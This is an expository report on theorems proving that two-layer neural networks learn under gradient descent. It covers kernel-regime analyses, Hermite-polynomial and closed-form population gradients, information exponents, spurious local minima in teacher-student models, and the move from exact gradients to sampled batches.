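# Regularised and population gradient descent in proofs that neural networks learn

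## What it means to prove that a neural network learns

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A computer measures how wrong the network's outputs are, works out which small change in the weights would reduce the error fastest, makes that change and repeats. This works very well in practice, but it is hard to explain why mathematically, even for networks far smaller than any in commercial use. Theorists in one branch of learning theory try to prove that gradient descent, started from random weights, ends at a network that predicts well on new data. Most of their theorems are about a modified version of training, in which they replace the gradient that a computer would use with a cleaner one or add terms to the quantity being minimised. They do this because they have largely been unable to analyse the unmodified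 procedure.

### The network and its losses

Much of the theory deals with the two-layer network, which has a single layer of hidden neurons between input and output. Given an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, the network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

Neuron $i$ takes the inner product of the input $x$ with its weight vector $w_i$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, called the activation. The activation is usually the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max\{0,z\}$. Each result $\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ is a feature of the input, determined by $w_i$, and the network combines its $m$ features using the output weights $a_i$.

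Suppose that examples $(x,y)$, an input with its correct label, come from some distribution $D$, and write $\theta$ for all the weights together. The squared loss on one example is $\ell(\theta;x,y)=(f(x;\theta)-y)^2$. Averaging it in two different ways gives two different objectives:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(\theta;x,y),\qquad \hat L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_j,y_j).$$

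The population loss $L$ is the expected loss over the data distribution $D$, so it measures error on new data. The training loss $\hat L$ is the average loss over $n$ collected examples. Only the training loss can be computed in practice, because $D$ is unknown.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses neither average directly. At each step it takes one example, or a small batch, and moves the weights a short distance $\eta$ times the gradient on that example:

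$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t;x_t,y_t).$$

If every example is fresh, the expected value of this gradient is $\nabla L(\theta_t)$, and SGD follows the population gradient plus noise that averages to zero. If the algorithm reuses examples from a fixed set, the expected value is $\nabla\hat L(\theta_t)$ instead. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, analyse the fresh-sample version. They point out that their theorem also covers a fixed training set if $D$ is the uniform distribution over that set, although the conclusion is then about the training loss. Population gradient descent removes the noise by using the exact $\nabla L$ at every step.

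### Teachers, students and guarantees

Any theorem about learning needs an assumption about where the labels come from, because no method can predict labels that have no relation to the inputs. A common assumption is that a fixed network, the teacher, generates them:

$$f_*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m_*}a_i^*\,\sigma(w_i^*\cdot x),$$

usually with $x$ drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The network in training is the student, and the training algorithm has access only to the inputs and the teacher's outputs. Real data do not come from a small network with Gaussian inputs. The setting has two conveniences all the same. Zero loss is achievable as soon as the student has as many neurons as the teacher, and one can check success neuron by neuron. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, prove a result of this finer kind, in which every student neuron in the limit either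 points along a teacher neuron or shrinks to nothing.

A full learning guarantee is a proof that, for a chosen target error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the trained network has population loss at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random initial weights and examples. The numbers of neurons, examples and steps must all be polynomial in quantities such as $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Without this restriction, the guarantee could require impractically large numbers of them. For $d=100$, $d^3$ is a million, while $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, give a recent example for deep networks, with polynomial width and polynomially many gradient steps. Their data come from a grammar with several levels of rewriting rules, and the number of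 examples is roughly the number of rules per symbol raised to the power of the number of levels.

Many well-known theorems prove less than this. Some show only that good weights exist, not that gradient descent finds them. Others show only that optimisation drives the training loss to zero. This can happen without any learning, since large networks can also reach zero training loss on randomly generated labels.

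### Why the loss is hard to minimise

A loss is convex if its value midway between two settings of the weights never exceeds the average of its values at those settings. Gradient descent on a convex loss, with small enough steps, approaches the lowest value from any starting point. The squared loss is convex in the output weights $a_i$ when the $w_i$ stay fixed, but not when the $w_i$ can also change, as an example with two neurons shows. Let the teacher be $|x_1|=\sigma(x_1)+\sigma(-x_1)$ and the student $\sigma(w_1\cdot x)+\sigma(w_2\cdot x)$. The student has zero loss at $w_1=e_1,\,w_2=-e_1$, where $e_1$ is the unit vector along the first coordinate, and also when the two neurons are swapped. Midway between these settings both weight vectors are zero, so the student's output is zero and the population loss is $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]=1$.

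Non-convexity can obstruct learning because gradient descent may stop at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) proves, with computer assistance, that the population loss has such minima even in a very favourable case. The inputs are Gaussian, the teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal and of length one, and the student has the same number of neurons as the teacher, from 6 to 20. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent often ended at these minima, and did so more often as the networks grew. Adding a few neurons to the student made the bad minima much rarer. A proof of learning therefore cannot assume that every local minimum is good enough. It has to follow the weights from their random start or change the loss surface.

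### The kernel regime

In 2018 theorists found conditions under which the path is easy to follow. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, started from the fact that the usual losses are convex as functions of the network's outputs, and become non-convex only as functions of its weights. When the weights stay near their initial values $\theta_0$, the output is close to its first-order expansion,

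$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$. Its features are the entries of $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which random initialisation fixes, so fitting it by least squares is a convex problem. The inner product $K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$ is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much a gradient step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit this kernel stays constant during training. Training is in the kernel regime when the weights move so little that the network acts as a linear model over fixed features.

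Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, made the argument work at finite width. Their network carries an extra factor $1/\sqrt m$, its output weights are fixed at random signs, and only the $w_i$ train. Let $u(t)$ be the vector of predictions on the $n$ training inputs, which have length one, and $y$ the vector of labels. In the limit of infinitely small steps,

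$$\frac{du}{dt}=H(t)\,(y-u(t)),\qquad H_{ij}(t)=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{m}\,\#\{r: w_r(t)\cdot x_i\ge 0,\ w_r(t)\cdot x_j\ge 0\},$$

where $\#$ counts the neurons that are active on both inputs. If the smallest eigenvalue of $H(t)$ stays above $\lambda_0/2$, the squared training error falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$. At a random start with large $m$, $H(0)$ is close to its expected value, and the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of that expected matrix is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

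It remains to show that $H$ hardly changes if the network is wide enough. $H$ changes only when neurons switch on or off on a training input, and it stays close enough to $H(0)$ as long as no weight vector moves further than about $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$. Because of the factor $1/\sqrt m$, the total movement of any one neuron is at most of order $\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\|/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0)$, and the initial error $\|y-u(0)\|$ is of order $\sqrt{n/\delta}$. The movement therefore stays within the limit once the width $m$ is of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$. Small movement depends on a stable kernel and a stable kernel depends on small movement, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the bootstrap structure of such proofs. The proof avoids circularity by considering the first moment at which either bound could fail and showing that no such moment exists.

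For a thousand training examples, the factor $n^6$ alone is $10^{18}$ neurons. Du and colleagues expected sharper probability estimates to lower the exponent. Their theorem covers only the training loss, but the same idea can also give guarantees on new data. Yehudai and Shamir prove that SGD from a standard initialisation reaches a population loss close to that of the best polynomial with bounded degree and coefficients, using a number of neurons exponential in the degree.

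A model can also enter this regime without being very wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the effect to the scale of the model's output. If the output of almost any model starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number $\alpha$, the weights need to move only a distance of order $1/\alpha$ to fit the data, and the linear approximation holds over such a short distance.

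### What fixed features leave out

Feature learning, in which hidden neurons change to represent structure in the target function, is absent by construction, and this limits what the theory can explain. Yehudai and Shamir considered a target consisting of a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs, which gradient methods can learn. They proved that, for a suitable neuron whose weight vector has norm $d^2$, if a weighted sum of $r$ random features with weights $u_i$ matches the neuron to within a squared error of $1/50$, then $r\cdot\max_i|u_i|$ must be exponential in $d$. This is consistent with their positive theorem, because low-degree polynomials cannot express a neuron with such large weights.

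In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave a distribution on which a regularised two-layer network needs fewer examples than predictors built from the neural tangent kernel. The label depends on the first two of $d$ coordinates, and the other $d-2$ are random signs. The kernel predictors need on the order of $d^2$ examples, however wide the network. A two-layer network at the global minimum of a loss with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, needs on the order of $d$ examples. Four neurons pointing along the two informative axes are enough for the task, but a fixed kernel cannot concentrate on those axes.

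Linearised networks also did worse in experiments on real images. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the linearised regime, while a ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. The lack of feature learning probably does not explain the whole gap. The linearised networks fitted only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attributed to poor numerical conditioning, and other researchers had reached 77.4% test accuracy with a specially designed linearised network.

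Papers differ on whether to say that networks learn features in the fixed-kernel regime. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) describes the fixed-kernel view as powerful but says it intentionally suppresses feature learning. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features in this regime can be defined so that they evolve during training. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that the change in each hidden neuron shrinks with width while the collective change does not. But the kernel that governs the predictions is constant under either definition, and the lower bound of Wei and colleagues applies to it.

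### Hermite polynomials

To go beyond the kernel regime, a proof has to track neurons that move a long way, and this means evaluating expectations such as $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_*\cdot x)]$ for changing $w$. With Gaussian inputs the standard tool is the family of Hermite polynomials, one for each degree. In the normalisation common to *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) and Zhou and Ge, the constant $h_0(z)=1$ comes first, followed by

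$$h_1(z)=z,\qquad h_2(z)=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3(z)=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

Their use rests on one identity. If $u$ and $v$ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[h_j(u)\,h_k(v)]=\begin{cases}\rho^k & \text{if } j=k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For degree two one can check it by hand: $\mathbb{E}[u^2v^2]=1+2\rho^2$, so $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(u^2-1)(v^2-1)]=\rho^2$.

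The Hermite expansion of an activation is $\sigma(z)=\sum_k c_k h_k(z)$, with coefficients $c_k=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)h_k(z)]$. For the ReLU, $c_0=1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, $c_1=1/2$ and $c_2=1/(2\sqrt\pi)$, and all odd coefficients after $c_1$ are zero. Now take two weight vectors $w$ and $w_*$ of length one. The variables $w\cdot x$ and $w_*\cdot x$ are standard Gaussians whose correlation is $w\cdot w_*$, the cosine of the angle between the vectors. All the cross terms vanish, which leaves

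$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_*\cdot x)]=\sum_{k\ge0}c_k^2\,(w\cdot w_*)^k.$$

An integral over $d$ dimensions has become a power series in a single number.

### Standard training and the departures from it

This report judges how far a theorem reaches by comparing its setting with standard training. Standard training means SGD or a common variant, applied to all layers together from random initialisation, with an ordinary loss and at most ordinary weight decay. The baseline that Chizat and colleagues ran before widening their networks is typical. They trained VGG-11 with momentum (a variant of SGD that carries over part of the previous step), batches of 128 images, a decaying step size, 70 passes through the data and no penalty on the weights. The only unusual choice was to subtract the network's initial output.

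Theorists depart from this in both the gradient and the objective. They analyse population gradient descent, so that formulas like the series above hold exactly and there is no sampling noise. They also add regularisers, which are terms that penalise some property of the weights, or substitute a different loss, and they often divide training into stages with a different objective in each. Some of these additions are familiar to practitioners. Penalties and constraints that exist mainly to make a proof work are non-standard regularisation.

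Zhou and Ge make both changes in a single proof. They run gradient descent on the population loss with a penalty of the same form as ordinary weight decay, but they shrink the penalty on a schedule and insert a middle stage that adjusts only the sizes of the neurons' contributions. They added this stage because nobody had proved that training both layers together converges between the early and final phases. Ren and colleagues report that positive results for networks of more than three layers are rare outside the kernel regime and infinite-width limits, and often need heavily modified algorithms. They include Allen-Zhu and Li's work on backward feature correction among these results. Backward feature correction is the improvement of lower-layer features when higher layers train together with them.

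## The population gradient in closed form

With Gaussian inputs, the population loss of a two-layer network reduces to an explicit function of the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. One can differentiate that function by hand and follow the path of gradient descent with ordinary calculus. To see why, expand the square in the population loss:

$$L=\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,g(w_i,w_j)-2\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j^*\,g(w_i,w_j^*)+\sum_{i,j}a_i^*a_j^*\,g(w_i^*,w_j^*),\qquad g(u,v)=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u\cdot x)\,\sigma(v\cdot x)].$$

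Each term involves only two neurons, however wide the network is. The numbers $u\cdot x$ and $v\cdot x$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $\|u\|^2$ and $\|v\|^2$, and covariance $u\cdot v$. Their joint distribution, and therefore $g$, depends only on the lengths of $u$ and $v$ and the angle $\theta$ between them.

For the ReLU the integral is short. Only the part of $x$ in the plane of $u$ and $v$ matters. In that plane the input has a uniformly random direction $\varphi$, measured here from $u$, and a squared length that averages 2. Both neurons are active on an arc of width $\pi-\theta$, so

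$$g(u,v)=\frac{\|u\|\|v\|}{2\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}2\cos\varphi\,\cos(\varphi-\theta)\,d\varphi=\frac{\|u\|\|v\|}{2\pi}\bigl(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\bigr).$$

Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, took this formula from earlier work on kernels and differentiated it:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial u}=\frac{1}{2\pi}\Bigl(\|v\|\sin\theta\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}+(\pi-\theta)\,v\Bigr).$$

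Adding such terms gives the exact population gradient of any two-layer ReLU network. The loss on a single example has a kink wherever $w\cdot x=0$, but averaging over inputs smooths the loss, so the population loss is differentiable except where a weight vector is zero.

### One neuron on the sphere

The simplest case shows what an exact gradient makes possible. Let the student be $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ and the teacher $\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$, with the same activation and with both weight vectors of length one. Write $\rho=w\cdot w_*$ for their overlap. The power series at the end of the discussion of Hermite polynomials gives $g(w,w_*)=\sum_k c_k^2\rho^k$ and $g(w,w)=g(w_*,w_*)=\sum_k c_k^2$, so

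$$L(w)=2\sum_{k\ge1}c_k^2\,(1-\rho^k).$$

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) proves this formula for a broad class of activations, with an added constant when the labels are noisy.

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. To keep $w$ at length one, remove from the gradient its component along $w$. Differentiating the series gives $\nabla L=-2\sum_k k\,c_k^2\rho^{k-1}\,w_*$, and removing from $w_*$ its component along $w$ leaves $w_*-\rho w$. Hence

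$$\frac{dw}{dt}=2\Bigl(\sum_{k\ge1}k\,c_k^2\rho^{k-1}\Bigr)(w_*-\rho w).$$

Now take the inner product of both sides with $w_*$. Since $w_*\cdot(w_*-\rho w)=1-\rho^2$,

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=2(1-\rho^2)\sum_{k\ge1}k\,c_k^2\,\rho^{k-1}.$$

The $d$-dimensional problem reduces to a differential equation for the overlap $\rho$. The coefficients are squares, so the right-hand side is positive whenever $0<\rho<1$, and any flow that starts with positive overlap converges to the teacher. The nonconvex loss therefore has no local minimum other than the teacher on that half of the sphere.

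The remaining question is how long the flow takes. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one, so for a random start each averages $1/d$, and $\rho$ begins at about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. Much larger values are rare: Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023), in *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*, bound the probability of starting above $a/\sqrt d$ by $e^{-a^2/4}/a$. At such small values the lowest power of $\rho$ dominates the sum. Let $s$ be the lowest degree, not counting zero, whose Hermite coefficient is nonzero. This is the information exponent, which Ben Arous and colleagues defined more generally as the order of the first nonzero derivative of the loss at $\rho=0$. Near the start,

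$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}\approx C\rho^{s-1},\qquad C=2s\,c_s^2.$$

Integrating from $\rho_0$ to an overlap of $1/2$ gives the escape time

$$T\approx\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{C}\Bigl(\dfrac12-\rho_0\Bigr) & s=1,\\[2mm] \dfrac1C\log\dfrac{1}{2\rho_0} & s=2,\\[2mm] \dfrac{\rho_0^{-(s-2)}-2^{s-2}}{(s-2)\,C} & s\ge3.\end{cases}$$

When $\rho_0=1/\sqrt d$, the time is constant for $s=1$, of order $\log d$ for $s=2$, and of order $d^{(s-2)/2}$ for $s\ge3$. The table gives values from these formulas in units of $1/C$.

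| Information exponent | Example of $\sigma(z)$ | Order of escape time | $d=10^4$ | $d=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\max\{0,z\}$ | constant | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | $z^2$ | $\log d$ | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | $z^3-3z$ | $d^{1/2}$ | 98 | 998 |
| 4 | $z^4-6z^2+3$ | $d$ | 4,998 | 499,998 |

Small changes to the activation can move it from one row to another. The cubic $z^3$ equals $\sqrt6\,h_3(z)+3h_1(z)$, so its information exponent is 1. Subtracting $3z$ removes the degree-one part and raises the exponent to 3. Ben Arous and colleagues state the same three regimes in steps of length $\delta/d$, a size suited to the noisy gradients of SGD. Using this step length multiplies each of the times by $d/\delta$. They treat these counts as the best case, since sampling noise should only make the problem harder.

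For $\sigma(z)=z^2$ the equation can be solved exactly. Here $c_2^2=2$ and the loss is $4(1-\rho^2)$, which agrees with the direct calculation $\mathbb{E}[(u^2-v^2)^2]=6-2(1+2\rho^2)$. Setting $q=\rho^2$ turns the flow into the logistic equation $dq/dt=16\,q(1-q)$, and from $q=1/d$ its solution is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{e^{16t}}{d-1}.$$

The flow reaches $q=1/2$ at time $\log(d-1)/16$, which is 0.58 for $d=10^4$. Getting from there to $q=0.99$ takes a further $\log(99)/16$, or 0.29, in any dimension. For higher exponents too, the dimension affects only the time spent near $\rho=0$, and close to the teacher the error shrinks exponentially at a rate independent of $d$.

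### Negative overlaps and mismatched activations

Half of all random starts have negative overlap, and what happens then depends on the activation. For the quadratic the flow goes to $-w_*$, which computes the same function as $w_*$. For the ReLU, differentiating the angle formula shows that the sum in the flow equation equals $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$. The angle therefore obeys

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac{(\pi-\theta)\sin\theta}{\pi},$$

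and it shrinks to zero from every start except the exactly opposite one.

With other activations, the flow can fail to recover the teacher from a negative overlap. With $\sigma=h_3$ the flow is $d\rho/dt=6\rho^2(1-\rho^2)$, so a negative overlap rises towards zero but never crosses it. With $\sigma=h_2+h_3$ it is $d\rho/dt=2(1-\rho^2)\,\rho\,(2+3\rho)$, and every start with $-1<\rho<0$ ends at $\rho=-2/3$. The loss there is $100/27\approx3.7$, only slightly below its value of 4 at zero overlap. So even a single neuron with an exactly known gradient can have a bad local minimum. *Joint Learning in the Gaussian Single Index Model* (2025) describes the same kind of trap for a student whose activation is fixed to the teacher's. Many theorems exclude it by assuming a positive initial overlap. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) justifies this assumption by noting that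 it holds with probability one half, and hence for a constant proportion of the neurons in a wide network.

The squares in the flow equation also require the student and teacher to share an activation. If the teacher has coefficients $c_k$ and the student has coefficients $b_k$, each $c_k^2$ becomes $b_kc_k$, which can be negative. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the loss is $-\rho^2+\rho^4$ plus a constant. The student still escapes from zero but stops at $\rho=1/\sqrt2$, at 45 degrees to the teacher. If the student is linear and the teacher is $z^2-1$, all the products are zero, so the loss is constant on the sphere and the gradient gives no information about the teacher.

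### Early theorems for ReLU networks

Theorists had used the ReLU formula before anyone defined the information exponent. Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, studied one neuron whose length can change as well as its direction. For half the squared loss, the gradient is

$$\frac12(w-w_*)+\frac{1}{2\pi}\Bigl(\theta\,w_*-\frac{\|w_*\|}{\|w\|}\sin\theta\,w\Bigr).$$

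The first part is half the gradient of a linear neuron, because the ReLU passes half of the inputs, and the second part is the correction for the nonlinearity. Tian proved that if $w$ starts closer to $w_*$ than the origin is, its distance to $w_*$ falls to zero. These starting points fill a ball around $w_*$ whose surface passes through the origin. Near the origin this surface is almost flat, so the ball contains almost half of any small ball centred at the origin. A start drawn uniformly from a small enough ball around the origin, with radius of order $\varepsilon\|w_*\|/\sqrt d$, therefore succeeds with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. If the starting radius exceeds $\|w_*\|$ by a constant factor, the chance of starting inside the ball around $w_*$ is exponentially small in $d$.

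The factor of one half comes from the proof method rather than from the problem. Brutzkus and Globerson obtained success probability $1-\delta$ for a family of networks that includes the single neuron. They cut the input into $k$ separate patches $x[1],\dots,x[k]$, apply the same weight vector, or filter, to each patch, and average:

$$f(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\sigma(w\cdot x[i]).$$

This is a simple convolutional network. Neurons on different patches always have orthogonal weight vectors, so the loss depends only on $\|w\|$ and the angle between $w$ and the teacher $w_*$. For $k>1$, the loss has a local maximum at zero, a unique minimum at $w_*$, and a saddle point at $-\frac{k-1}{k+\pi-1}w_*$, directly opposite the teacher. Each gradient step replaces $w$ by a nonnegative multiple of $w$ plus a nonnegative multiple of $w_*$. The angle to the teacher therefore never grows, and gradient descent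 cannot reach the saddle unless it starts exactly opposite the teacher. Brutzkus and Globerson also showed that $w$ stays away from zero, where the gradient is discontinuous, and concluded that the loss falls to order $\varepsilon$ within order $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps.

With several independent neurons, each student neuron also has to match a different teacher neuron. Tian analysed $K$ student neurons and an orthonormal teacher from a symmetric start, in which student neuron $j$ has coordinate $x$ along teacher neuron $j$ and coordinate $y$ along each of the others. Gradient flow preserves this symmetry, so again only two numbers change. If $x>y$ at the start, however slightly, the flow converges to the teacher's weights. If $x=y$, all the student neurons are identical and remain so, and the flow ends at a saddle point. In Tian's simulations, even when the student's weights started tiny and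 pointed straight at the teacher's, both coordinates grew at first, as every neuron fitted what the teacher neurons have in common, and then $y$ fell back. The theorem explains how neurons specialise, but its starting point depends on the teacher's weights, which are unknown in real training.

*Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation* (Li and Yuan, 2017) removed that dependence by changing the architecture. Neuron $i$ has the weight vector $e_i+w_i$, where $e_i$ is the unit vector along coordinate $i$, and the network sums the outputs of its $d$ neurons. The fixed part $e_i$ assigns each student neuron to one teacher neuron in advance, so swapping neurons no longer gives an equivalent solution. Let $W$ and $W^*$ be the matrices with columns $w_i$ and $w_i^*$. Training converges in two phases if $W^*$ and the initial $W$ both have spectral norm (the largest factor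 by which a matrix stretches a vector) below a small constant.

During the first phase the negative gradient may point away from $W^*$. What shrinks is the gap between the total lengths of the two sets of neurons,

$$G=\sum_i\bigl(\|e_i+w_i^*\|-\|e_i+w_i\|\bigr).$$

Once $G$ is small, the inner product of the negative gradient with $W^*-W$ is at least $0.03\,\|W^*-W\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The negative gradient then points partly towards the teacher, so each small step from then on reduces the distance to it. In a simulation with a $1500\times1500$ matrix, Li and Yuan saw this inner product start negative and turn positive after about 15 steps. In another simulation, with 100 inputs, the network with the fixed part recovered the teacher in all five runs, while the same network without it did not.

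Li and Yuan call their algorithm SGD, but they model each stochastic gradient as the population gradient plus zero-mean noise whose norm is bounded by a small constant (at most $10^{-4}$ in their lemmas). The gradient on a single Gaussian example has no such bound, so their theorem is best read as a result about population gradient descent with small errors.

### Bad minima in the exact loss

The population loss can have bad local minima even when it has an exact formula, as Safran and Shamir proved for orthonormal teachers like Tian's. They ran gradient descent on the exact loss from 1,000 random starts for each network size. With equal numbers of student and teacher neurons, it ended at a bad local minimum in 0.3% of runs with 6 neurons, 34.6% with 10, 80.3% with 15 and 94% with 20. With one extra student neuron, the rate was 0.1% for 8 teacher neurons but 49.1% for 19. With two or more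 extra neurons, up to 20 in total, they found no bad minima. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, saw SGD fail in the same setting even with fresh examples at every step, so a shortage of data does not explain the failures.

At the minimum for 6 neurons, five student neurons each lie close to a different teacher neuron, with a coordinate of 0.99 along it, and lean towards the sixth teacher neuron, with a coordinate of 0.31. The last student neuron points away from the sixth teacher neuron, with a coordinate of $-0.60$. The first five together approximate the sixth teacher neuron, and no small change to the student neurons reduces the loss. The error is modest, with half the squared loss equal to 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for the best constant prediction. A practitioner might not notice it, but a theorist cannot prove that gradient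 descent recovers the teacher if it can end at this minimum.

The closed form made a rigorous proof of these minima possible. Safran and Shamir took the point where gradient descent stopped and used the formulas to compute the gradient and second derivatives there with guaranteed precision. For 6 neurons, they found a nearly zero gradient and a smallest curvature of at least 0.0046. Together with a bound on the third derivatives, these values imply that a true local minimum lies within about $10^{-7}$ of the point. The argument extends to inputs of any higher dimension, and in high dimension to nearly all teachers with random Gaussian weights, because their weight vectors are almost orthogonal. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) later described infinite families of these minima, starting at dimension 6, and proved that adding one or two neurons turns them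 into saddle points.

The difficulty comes largely from the terms $g(w_i,w_j)$ that couple the student neurons to each other. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (2024) analyses a correlation loss, which rewards agreement with the teacher and omits those terms. Under this loss, if the teacher directions are orthogonal and the activation has no Hermite components of degree one or two, each student neuron converges to the nearest teacher direction, and about $k\log k$ student neurons are enough to find all $k$ directions. In simulations, the loss failed when the teacher directions were too far from orthogonal.

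Bad minima also appear in convolutional networks if the output weights are trained. In *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) took the network of Brutzkus and Globerson, replaced the average over patches with a weighted sum $\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w\cdot x[i])$, and trained both $w$ and $a$. They kept the filter's effective length at one. The negative gradient then turns the filter towards the teacher's filter $w_*$ with a strength proportional to $(a\cdot a_*)(\pi-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w_*$. The filter therefore reaches $w_*$ if $a\cdot a_*$ stays positive, but turns to $-w_*$ if it stays negative. In the second case, the output weights settle at the best values for the reversed filter, which gives a local minimum with a loss of order $\|a_*\|^2$.

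Whether $a\cdot a_*$ can change sign depends on the teacher. The gradient for $a$ contains a term that pulls the sum of the student's output weights towards the sum of the teacher's. If the teacher's sum is large, this term makes $a\cdot a_*$ positive even when it starts negative. If the teacher's positive and negative output weights cancel, the term doesn't have this effect. Du and colleagues tested this with filters of length 6, between 25 and 100 patches, and 5,000 random starts for each setting, varying the ratio $(\sum_i a_i^*)^2/\|a_*\|^2$. When the ratio was zero, gradient descent found the teacher in half of the runs for every number of patches. With 25 patches, the success rate rose to 73% at a ratio of 4 and 100% at a ratio of 9. With 100 patches, it was still 90% at a ratio of 25. They also proved that for any random pair of filter and output weights, at least one of the four combinations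 of signs leads to the teacher, so trying all four always finds it.

Brutzkus and Globerson found a different obstacle when patches overlap. For a filter of length two that moves one coordinate at a time, they constructed a teacher for which gradient descent stays in a suboptimal region with probability at least $1/4$. In experiments with more than 1,200 teachers and various overlaps, a random start reached the teacher with probability at least $1/17$ in every case, so a few dozen restarts would normally be enough.

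### Which steps need Gaussian inputs

The proofs use two properties of the Gaussian distribution, which Bruna and colleagues separate. It is rotation-invariant, and its projection onto any line is Gaussian, whatever the dimension. The reduction to lengths and angles needs only rotation invariance. For the ReLU, any rotation-invariant distribution also gives the same formula up to a constant factor, because the integral over the arc used only a uniformly random direction in the plane. Tian, Li and Yuan, and Du and colleagues all remark that their analyses extend to rotation-invariant inputs, at least in part.

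The power series in $\rho$ requires Gaussian inputs, because an activation can respond to the length of the input as well as its direction, and the Hermite identity that removes the cross terms holds only for Gaussian pairs. For inputs that are rotationally symmetric but not Gaussian, Bruna and colleagues replaced Hermite polynomials with spherical harmonics, their counterparts on the sphere. They also showed that a weaker condition can replace the exact formula: the gradient's pull towards the teacher must be at least a constant times $(1-\rho)(\rho-b)^{s-1}$ whenever $\rho\ge b$, with $b$ of order $1/\sqrt d$. This condition allows the loss to be irregular in a thin band around zero overlap, and a random start lies above that band with constant probability. For inputs that are close to Gaussian but not rotationally symmetric, they proved that the direction can be learned efficiently when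 the information exponent is at most 2.

Gaussian inputs with correlated coordinates are an intermediate case. Li and Yuan's result holds, with slightly worse constants, if the covariance matrix is close to the identity. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* needs an extra assumption on the Hermite coefficients so that the first nonzero term still controls the gradient.

Brutzkus and Globerson proved that learning their non-overlapping filter to within a small error is NP-complete if the input distribution is unrestricted, even though the labels come from a network of the same form. They also ran AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size of each weight, on two training sets of 800 examples labelled by the same teacher. It recovered the teacher on Gaussian inputs. On inputs built from a hard combinatorial problem, it stopped at a loss of 0.06, compared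 with about 0.1 for setting all the weights to zero.

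## From exact gradients to samples

In practice, the exact population gradient has to be estimated from examples. Theorists often prove a result for the exact gradient, then show that training with enough examples follows nearly the same path. In some problems this takes far more examples than the exact analysis suggests. Sampling can also help, because training that reuses examples can find directions that have almost no effect on the population gradient.

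### Replacing the gradient with a batch average

The usual argument has three steps. It begins by drawing a fresh batch of $B$ examples for every update and using the average gradient

$$\hat g_t=\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla\ell(\theta_t;x_j,y_j).$$

Because the examples are new, the expected value of $\hat g_t$ equals $\nabla L(\theta_t)$. With a reused batch, this equality fails after one update because the weights have already moved to fit those examples.

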